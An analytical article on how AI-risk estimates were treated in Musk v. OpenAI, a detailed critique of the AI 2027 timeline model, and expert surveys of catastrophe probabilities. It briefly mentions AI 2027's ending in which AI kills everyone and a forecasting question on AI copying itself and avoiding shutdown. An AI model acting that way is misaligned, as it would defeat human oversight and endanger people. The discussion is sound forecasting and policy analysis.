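Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable mission in order to make money. He also sued Microsoft, a major investor, accusing it of helping them. His lawyers wanted the jury to hear from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook.

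### Russell's four opinions

Russell proposed to tell the jury that AI is a powerful and transformative technology and carries substantial risks unless people learn more about how it works and how to control it. He would also say that companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost everything, despite those risks. His fourth opinion was that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately.

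OpenAI asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude all of it. On 25 March, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) admitted the first three opinions and excluded the fourth.

OpenAI argued that Russell's testimony was irrelevant because he had not examined the company's own safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers replied that his views on AI's power and risks could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments by pursuing profit. OpenAI also said that his opinion about incentives rested on "nothing more than Russell's say-so" and an anonymous news article. She thought his nearly fifty years of studying AI, together with evidence of massive private investment in it, were enough to support the opinion.

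The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* reported that OpenAI's motion called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist". The Midas Project, a campaign group that OpenAI had subpoenaed during the lawsuit, pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That makes "alarmist" hard to take seriously, but it does not address OpenAI's objection to the probabilities, because the statement gave no probabilities.

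### Why the judge excluded the opinion on catastrophe

Russell's summary of his fourth opinion contained no number either, but he had supported the opinion by citing other people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. OpenAI objected that these estimates were "unsourced hearsay" that he had not analysed himself.

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers to prove what it asserts. Courts distrust it because the other side cannot question the person who made it. Experts have some freedom to use hearsay, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient from laboratory results, but they must use it to form their own opinion. At a hearing on 13 March, Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own opinion. Gonzalez Rogers held that an expert cannot be merely a "conduit" for what others have said.

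She also relied on Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that jurors might worry about themselves and their families. An unsupported probability has little value as evidence, so even a moderate risk of frightening the jury could outweigh it.

Russell had acknowledged the problem when lawyers questioned him under oath in December 2025. According to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he could not say where the widely quoted estimates came from. He described one of them, a 25% risk, as its author's best guess given everything that person understood. He also said many leading experts and company heads gave figures in the same range.

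An official could easily mistake this for strong evidence. One person's guess appears in an interview and then in a professor's report, and each repetition makes it look as if someone has checked it. If Russell repeats a 25% estimate without analysing it, his fifty years in the field add no evidence for it, just as a follower's endorsement adds none in Goldman's calculation. By September 2026 such figures had reached a much wider public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after millions of people learned that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

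### What 1 to 3% a year would mean

Accounts conflict somewhat over whether Russell had his own estimate. Local News Matters, which covered the March hearing, reported that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to him an estimated risk of 1 to 3% a year over ten years. Musk's lawyers gave no figure and said they had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support Russell's view that there was a risk.

Russell's answers in December fit his own side's account better. The lawyer may have been giving other people's estimates as annual risks, since a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year and a 25% risk is about 3%. This is only a guess, but it would explain why the two sides described the same report so differently.

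The risk over ten years is one minus the chance of getting through all ten years safely. At 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year is 0.99 and the chance of getting through ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, so the ten-year risk is 9.6%. At 3% a year, it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26.3%. Adding up the annual risks would give 30%, which is slightly too high because it counts the risk in later years even if the catastrophe has already happened.

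Over 30 years, the same annual rates would give 26% and 60%. So "1% a year" and "about one in four over 30 years" can be the same forecast, although the first sounds much milder. If the lawyer had meant 1 to 3% for the whole decade, the annual risk would be about 0.1 to 0.3%. Anyone who hears a probability of catastrophe therefore needs to know what period it covers.

The calculation also assumes the same risk every year, which is doubtful for AI. Most of the danger might come in the few years after developers build a new capability, or the risk might fall as they learn to control their systems. A forecaster who gives an annual rate should say whether they expect it to stay constant.

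Russell himself offered one number, a standard for acceptable risk rather than a forecast. He said that people would accept an extinction risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the background risk from asteroids. A risk of 1% a year is a million times higher. Even if the experts' estimates were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above his standard, so his argument needs much less precision than a figure like 25% suggests.

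It does need his standard, though, which is a judgement about what people would tolerate. A government might accept more risk from a technology that could cure diseases, and its decision threshold would also depend on the cost of reducing the risk.

### The damages expert whose numbers the judge admitted

Musk's lawyers had another expert whose numbers were disputed, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan. He estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value, and from this calculated that OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongly gained between $79 billion and $134 billion. The companies' lawyers called his method "made up" and his results unverifiable, and said Musk was seeking up to 2,900 times what he had put in, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026).

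At the March hearing, Gonzalez Rogers said that jurors would understand he was "pulling these numbers out of the air", The Information reported. She added "or 2%" when Musk's lawyer mentioned the range of 50 to 75%.

Her 2% is useful for testing how much Wazzan's figures depend on Musk's share of the credit, though she did not offer it as an estimate. BTW Media's *Judge questions Musk's $134bn OpenAI damages claim* gives his figure for OpenAI's gains alone as $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion. If that figure is proportional to Musk's share of the credit, cutting the share to 2% would reduce it to less than $3 billion.

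The judge admitted Wazzan's testimony anyway. He had based the percentage on four factors: Musk's share of the early funding, the stake Musk would have had under a 2017 proposal by OpenAI's founders, Musk's stake in his own AI company xAI, and his non-financial help. She found that Wazzan had explained why each factor mattered and how together they led to his range. He had also cited financial literature and his own experience of funding startups. She did not require an accepted method, because valuing startups is uncertain and the facts were unusual. She treated the complaint that he had picked convenient factors as a question of how much weight his testimony deserved, not whether it could be admitted.

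### Does the distinction hold?

Unlike Russell, Wazzan put forward his number as his own opinion. OpenAI's lawyers could ask him how a stake in xAI, which Musk launched in 2023, could show who deserves credit for OpenAI, which Musk had left in 2018, and Wazzan would have to defend his answer. If they asked Russell why the risk of extinction was 25% and not 5%, he could only say that somebody else believed it.

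It is less clear that Wazzan had a better method, and the judge may have been too lenient with him. Two economists could consider the same four factors and arrive at 20% and 75%, and she did not explain in her order why the factors supported his range over a lower one. The Supreme Court had warned in *Joiner* about this kind of gap between the data and the conclusion. There was also no obvious way to test his percentage against a known answer. She left the complaint about his choice of factors to the jury, citing decisions from 2013 and 2022, before Rule 702 was amended to stop judges from leaving too much to juries.

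Russell could perhaps have answered the hearsay objection by adopting a figure as his own and listing his reasons. OpenAI could then have questioned him about it, but that would not have made it accurate. Grigson's prediction to the Barefoot jury, for example, was entirely his own, and he said he was 100% certain of it.

A better reason to treat the two experts differently is that their numbers served different purposes. If OpenAI had wrongly profited, the court would need some estimate of how much, and a rough one might be the best available. But it could decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to a donor without knowing the probability of human extinction.

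Gonzalez Rogers also limited the harm Wazzan's numbers could do. In March she indicated that any jury finding on damages would probably be only advisory. In April she separated liability from remedies and kept Wazzan away from the jury altogether, BTW Media reported.

### What the jury heard

The judge broadened the restriction on Russell during the trial. On 30 April, before the jury came in, OpenAI objected to a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that the judge had barred only numerical probabilities, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She ruled that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

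Molo's reading was plausible. Gonzalez Rogers had found the opinion unfairly prejudicial "to the extent" that it relied on unsupported probabilities, which suggests that Russell could have given the rest of it. But she had then granted OpenAI's motion as to the entire opinion.

In April she also gave a different explanation, telling the lawyers that the trial was about a charitable trust and that she would not let AI safety sidetrack it. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her as saying "There are risks, sure" and adding that a federal court might one day hold a trial on them. Relevance is a sensible reason to keep extinction out of a dispute over a charity, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can estimate the risk.

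The jury heard about extinction anyway, because Musk testified that he had worried AI "could also kill everyone". SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026) reports that after one such remark the judge told him, "They got it. It's enough." His fears were relevant to why he had helped found OpenAI, whether or not they were justified. Still, it was odd that jurors heard the most extreme claim from a party to the lawsuit and not from the expert, whom OpenAI could have questioned about the evidence for it.

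Russell testified on 4 May about dangers including discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbot users who spiral into psychosis, according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. He also said that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was a threat to humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) observed that this did not answer the central legal question.

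On 18 May, the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Wazzan's figures were right.

### How far a regulator should follow the ruling

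Gonzalez Rogers decided that one expert could not pass on other people's probabilities to a jury in a case about a charity. She did not find that the estimates were wrong or that the risk was unreal, and she let Russell testify that AI presents substantial risks. It would therefore be misleading for a lobbyist to tell a minister that a federal court has rejected AI extinction estimates as unscientific. Her decision also would not bind another trial judge, even on the same question.

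The rules on hearsay and jury prejudice do not bind regulators, and most of what they read would count as hearsay in a courtroom. They can keep an unexplained 25% estimate on file while they ask the person who first gave the number how they arrived at it, something Russell could not do for the court.

Russell thought that the 25% estimate took into account, among other things, how likely governments were to regulate AI. An official deciding whether to regulate cannot use such a figure as the risk of doing nothing. In an invented example, a forecaster thinks the risk is 40% without a new law and 10% with one, and that the law has an even chance of passing. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 25%, but the official needs the other two figures, because the difference between them is how much the law would reduce the risk.

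If the author replies that the number is only a gut feeling, the official should record it as one person's guess and count it once, however many reports repeat it.

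## AI 2027: checking a published timeline model

Stuart Russell could not say how anyone had arrived at a 25% risk of extinction, so OpenAI's lawyers had nothing to check. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) were much more open about their forecast of AI progress in *AI 2027*. They released their inputs, reasoning and about 300 lines of code, and people outside the project were soon running the code with different numbers.

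*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. It has two endings, and in one, AI kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks.

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but it was not their central estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and 2029 a 10% chance, and leaves the other 55% for later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the event will probably happen after 2029. The authors added a note about this in November 2025. Eli Lifland, one of them, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vaguer forecasts are more likely to be true, but that he saw value in working through a specific possibility in detail, even an unlikely one.

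### From coding tasks to a superhuman coder

The story's dates are based on a separate document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which tried to predict when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". The paper defines this as an AI that the company could run at 30 copies for every research engineer it has, using 5% of its computing power, with each copy completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company could check whether its AI meets this definition, unlike von der Leyen's "approaching human reasoning".

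Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used 170 tasks that call for research or software engineering skills. The horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and about every 3.5 months since 2024, though the faster figure came from few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months and started from 15 minutes, the length of the longest task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete with 80% reliability.

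Jurkovic and Lifland also had to decide what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose about 1.5 months of work. Lifland chose 10 years, which is 80 times longer, because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real work.

METR gives several reasons to agree with him. The people it pays to attempt the tasks have about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task with little background, like a new employee. Lifland and Jurkovic note that on problems in METR's own code, such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew the code. The tasks are also tidy enough for a computer to grade, and AI does worse on messy ones. The horizon is also easy to misread. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance at every task of roughly that length. It always succeeded at about a third of them and always failed at another third.

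### Why all the doublings fit into 45 months

Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months, or about 250 working hours, is a thousandfold increase and takes about ten doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, this would take 45 months. But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned that an AI able to do a one-month project would need little extra skill to do a two-month one.

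On that curve the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65, and so on. Call the total time for all the doublings S:

S = 4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + …

0.9 × S = 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.1 × S = 4.5, so S is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and a horizon that starts growing in March 2025 becomes infinite in December 2028. The calculation uses neither the starting horizon nor the target.

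In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal put 2030 into the formula and got a negative number with an imaginary part. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger who calls himself "certainly no expert" on AI, did not think this was fatal in itself, since a formula can be a good approximation for a few years and absurd later. But he wanted a strong reason for choosing such an odd curve and found none. One argument for the curve, about companies releasing their models sooner after training, actually counted against it, and Lifland and Jurkovic later marked it as mistaken.

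The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The table gives the results for both targets and for other values of the 10% rate, before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to Jurkovic's target (1.5 months) | Months to Lifland's target (10 years) | Months for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | No limit |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
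| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's much harder target adds more than two years to the forecast with steady doublings, but only eight months with the 10% rate. The curve therefore makes a large disagreement between the two forecasters look unimportant.

A Reddit user called mambo-12345 exposed the problem by changing one number in the code, the starting horizon, from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. No human task is that short, so an AI with such a horizon can do essentially nothing. The simulation's most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035.

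Fifteen nanoseconds is 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes, a difference of about 36 doublings. These would add more than 13 years if every doubling took the same time, but they add only 15 months because the formula makes each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The median moved as far as 2035 presumably because more than half of the simulated runs used other curves.

Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the chance of a superexponential curve, since the arguments for such a curve are stronger when AI can already do long tasks. That is reasonable, but the code did not make this adjustment, and a reader of the original results could not have known it was needed. The test relied only on the expectation that a forecast should change a great deal if today's AI were useless, so it required no view about AI.

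titotal also objected that the 10% rate carried no uncertainty, although he considered it one of the most influential numbers in the model. Lifland added some in May 2025, and it delayed his median by only a month. This does not quite answer the objection. Spreading a guess evenly around 10% will not move the middle of the results much, whereas a different central guess would, as the table shows.

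### A backtest that pointed to a bug

The model also assumed that AI was already speeding up AI research and that this speedup would grow until a superhuman coder arrived. Every run included this assumption, so even the curve called "exponential" grew faster than exponentially.

titotal ran that part of the model backwards to 2022. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than it had been three years earlier. But Jurkovic had estimated, in the same document, that AI tools were making algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster than it would have been without them.

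In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in this part of the code. Suppose AI makes research 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when a superhuman coder arrives. They meant the boost, the part above 1, to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the boost would be 0.1 × √75, or 0.87, making research 1.87 times as fast. The code instead grew the whole multiplier from 1.1 to 8.5, which made research 3.06 times as fast at the same point. They estimated that the mistake moved the median date by about nine months.

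The intended formula makes the boost shrink towards zero further back in time, so the speed never falls below 1. The formula in the code lets it fall below 1, which would mean AI once slowed research down. titotal's backtest revealed the problem about half a year before anyone announced the programming error, but he attributed it to a badly chosen equation.

### Two curves, an unused fit and the wrong graph

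METR had 11 data points at the time. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the two fitted almost equally well. One curve gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story for ignoring some of the points, and their predictions for the arrival of the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. METR had compared a steady exponential with a straight line and with one kind of accelerating curve, and found that the exponential fitted much better. titotal thought METR was right not to try anything more complicated with so little data.

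Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second method, which predicts when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and then adds time for each skill the benchmark leaves out. They fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which gave a date in 2026, but titotal found nothing in the code that used this curve. The simulation instead used ranges the forecasters had entered by hand, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Titotal could check this because the code was public, whereas AT&T's lawyers had needed documents from a competitor to trace Shapiro's numbers to their source.

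titotal at first called the write-up false on this point because he thought it had left out the hand-entered dates. He later found them in a table, apologised and withdrew the word. He still thought that most readers would assume the fitted curve fed into the simulation, and Lifland agreed to make this clearer. Lifland defended the adjustment itself, since he saw no reason to ignore what he knew beyond the data. That is a fair way to forecast, but a reader needs to know which numbers came from a fit and which from a person.

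The forecasts depended heavily on the forecasters' judgement. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* reports that a team of professional forecasters used the same second method with their own inputs and got a median of January 2032. They allowed 18 months for the step from working with constant automatic feedback to working without it, while Lifland had allowed 6 and Jurkovic 3. Lifland and Jurkovic published FutureSearch's results next to their own, and readers could learn more about the uncertainty from that comparison than from any of the curves.

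The most widely shared graph did not come from the model. It showed time horizons rising along a steep curve, and the caption listed each doubling as 15% easier than the last, although the model used 10%. The graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed to titotal that the graph was only meant to give "a rough sense" of the model. But Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, a co-author, had plotted new AI systems on versions of it and presented the match as weak evidence for the forecast.

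The graph could also mislead critics. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, *tdko's Shortform* called this strong evidence against the superexponential curve, which on the graph reached 4 hours by the end of the year. But with median inputs and no extra boost from AI research, the model's formula gives about half an hour for August, only slightly above GPT-5's result, and one hour for December.

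### The authors' reply

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the graph was misleading and that titotal had found several other mistakes, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty. But they argued that the mistakes did not undermine their main conclusion, that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland's updated models still put the chance at roughly 25–40%. He added that the chance would be much lower, but still above 10%, for someone sure that the time-horizon curve had no built-in acceleration.

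This last figure is the best part of their defence, because even when they concede the most disputed assumption, the probability could still exceed a regulator's decision threshold. But the figure depends on the rest of the model, including the research speed-up, where the bug was later found.

They also argued that theirs was the best timelines forecast available and invited critics to produce a better one. That is a good reason to publish a forecast, but the best one available may still be too poor to act on. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which an official should want to see on the first page. Lifland had hesitated to include a disclaimer earlier, partly because he feared that some readers would then dismiss a forecast he considered informative.

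titotal's advice was to avoid plans that depend on any such forecast and choose ones that would work under extreme uncertainty. Some readers who accepted nearly all his technical points disagreed with him here. They argued that ignoring the forecast means acting on some other model, usually an unstated one in which nothing much changes. They also doubted that policies which work on every timeline exist, since the sensible preparations for powerful AI in three years differ from those for thirty.

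How good a timeline model needs to be depends on the policy a regulator wants to justify with it. A flawed model is enough to justify requiring developers to report what their AI systems can do, because that rule is useful whether the superhuman coder arrives in 2027 or 2035. The regulator would need a much better model to justify a measure that is worthwhile only if the date is right, such as an expensive emergency programme that would lapse in 2028.

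### How the dates moved

Lifland's May 2025 update moved his medians from August 2027 to February 2029 with the first method, and from December 2028 to March 2030 with the second. Most of the shift came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. At the end of 2025, the authors replaced both methods with a new model and a new milestone, the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

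The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

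A lay reader can check the simplest version of the last one. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the boost, meaning the speed multiplier minus 1, doubled every 5 months. He thought an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. Going from a boost of 1 to a boost of 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

However, his estimate of the present boost was very uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated their own boost at a factor of 4, while a METR study had found one as low as 1.04, though METR thought its figures were too low. The same calculation gives September 2027 with a starting boost of 4 and spring 2030 with 1.04.

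All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that they had done so independently. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project admitted that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. By Goldman's reasoning, this agreement should count for much less than agreement between separate teams.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

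The original forecast depended heavily on AI accelerating its own development, and by late 2026 there was some direct evidence about this. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

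Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a 90% increase is 72%. Starting from 1.4 instead of 1.9, the figure is about 1.3.

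Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster, which is a real concern. METR took no payment, and its table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss at least shows readers what is missing. But an official would be relying on METR's judgement, as the judge in a breast implant case relied on a neutral panel, but without being able to read the studies.

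The choice of estimate affects whether Anthropic can be judged to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in its safety policy. The threshold applies when progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her reading is reasonable if the estimate is 1.9 times but would be hard to defend if it is 1.4, and the two estimates differ in whether they count other companies' models.

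Five days after METR's report, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before the report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They estimate that the AI-driven speed-up is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

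Forecasters should change their minds after a surprise like that, and these forecasters explained why they did. Still, METR's report was the largest single influence on the change, and METR itself describes the report's central figures as uncertain. The milestone had also changed again, so anyone comparing the forecasts over time has to distinguish between a superhuman coder, an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher, each with its own forecast date.

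### Was the method sound, and was the forecast close?

The April 2025 method was not a sound way to derive a date. Its most influential curve barely depended on how capable AI already was, an error in its code shifted the date by nine months, and many of its inputs were personal guesses about skills that no benchmark measured. The authors deserve credit for making these problems discoverable, since they would have received far less criticism if they had published only the graph.

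Whether the forecast was accurate is a separate question, and it can't be fully answered yet because 2027 has not begun. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the story. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75%. By August 2026 their estimate was 70–90%, though they had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They judged their account of coding automation in early 2026 to be very accurate. But they had expected China to merge its AI projects into a national effort by the middle of the year, and as far as they could tell, that had not happened.

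Regulators can also check the model against measured time horizons, which do not depend on the authors' grading. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that a model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, so their starting point of 15 minutes at 80% corresponds to roughly 75 minutes at 50%. If that horizon had doubled every 7 months, METR's long-run rate, it would have reached about 4.5 hours by April 2026, 13 months later. Steady doubling every 4.5 months gives about 9 hours, and the superexponential curve gives about 12. METR's measurement for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out that month, was at least 16 hours, according to Metavert.

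The curve that titotal criticised most therefore came closest, and the simplest extrapolation of the long-run trend was much too slow. This is some evidence for the faster pace but hardly any for that particular curve, because the gap between 9 and 12 hours is tiny compared with the measurement uncertainty. As Understanding AI points out, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before, ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" and stressed that this caveat was not a formality.

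More measurements of the same kind will not settle the question, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Jurkovic's target was about 250 hours, at the stricter 80% standard. METR has early results from another benchmark in which AI completed coding tasks that would take a person weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program, but these results don't extend the original trend line.

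The arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027 would not show that the 2025 model was right. The model's bug and its neglect of diminishing returns both made the date too early, and they may have offset something else that it missed. A late arrival would not prove the critics right about AI either, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters over the previous 18 months had expected too little progress.

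An official reading the forecast in April 2025 could not have known which errors would cancel out. But even FutureSearch, whose median forecast was in the 2030s, considered 2027 conceivable, so the official could have planned for a real chance of a superhuman coder within three years without trusting the forecast's curve, graph or predicted month.

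## Expert estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

Nobody can check a probability of human extinction by 2100 against measured progress every few months, as readers can with the dates in *AI 2027*. Such probabilities also often circulate without explanation. In *Musk v. Altman*, the judge excluded Stuart Russell's opinion on catastrophe partly because he was passing on other people's numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute collects estimates more carefully by asking many people the same precisely worded questions, publishing their reasons and scoring the answers when it can.

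### The 2022 tournament

The Institute recruited 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and the others were superforecasters. They estimated the probabilities of threats to humanity, wrote down their reasons and argued with each other for four months.

The Institute could not easily reward participants for accuracy, because a correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded. On long-range questions, it instead rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts. The idea is that if careful thought brings people closer to the truth, the best way to predict what other careful people will say is to think carefully yourself. But when there is little evidence, participants may earn more by guessing what the others already believe. The Institute has since published the median forecasts, so participants in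 a repeat of the tournament could start from those.

The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, but estimates varied widely within each group. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. The experts were also not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended meetups of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

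The arguments changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where events were unlikely to prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The gap between their near-term and long-term forecasts need not reflect bias, since a person can consistently expect ordinary progress for a decade and disaster later, but their overestimate of others' worry is harder to explain without bias.

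### Sceptics and worried experts compare notes

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute, in April and May 2023, with 22 people who disagreed strongly. Nine superforecasters and two specialists formed the sceptical group. The other 11 were specialists worried about AI, recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists. This group's estimates therefore show what worried experts think, and quoting them as the view of experts in general would be misleading.

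Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their changes.

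The sceptics and the worried participants both thought powerful AI was likely to arrive by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be difficult. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap between their forecasts, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

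Both groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had acquired dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the groups, so officials probably can't rely on a few more years of evidence to settle the argument.

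The sceptics still gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, compared with the worried group's 40%. Such outcomes included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 averages about 1 in 64,000 a year over 77 years, more than a thousand times the 1 in 100 million that Russell thought people would accept. An official might have reason to act on either group's number, depending on the decision threshold.

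### Newer panels and the definition of catastrophe

The Institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The experts make regular forecasts, mostly about things that can be measured within a few years, such as AI's share of American electricity use.

In May and June 2026 the Institute asked the panel about harm. The answers appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and in Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). This table sets them beside the 2022 estimate:

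| What AI would have to cause | By | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| The deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.3% |
| The same | 2050 | 2% |
| The same | 2100 | 5% |
| Human extinction (2022 tournament) | 2100 | 3% |

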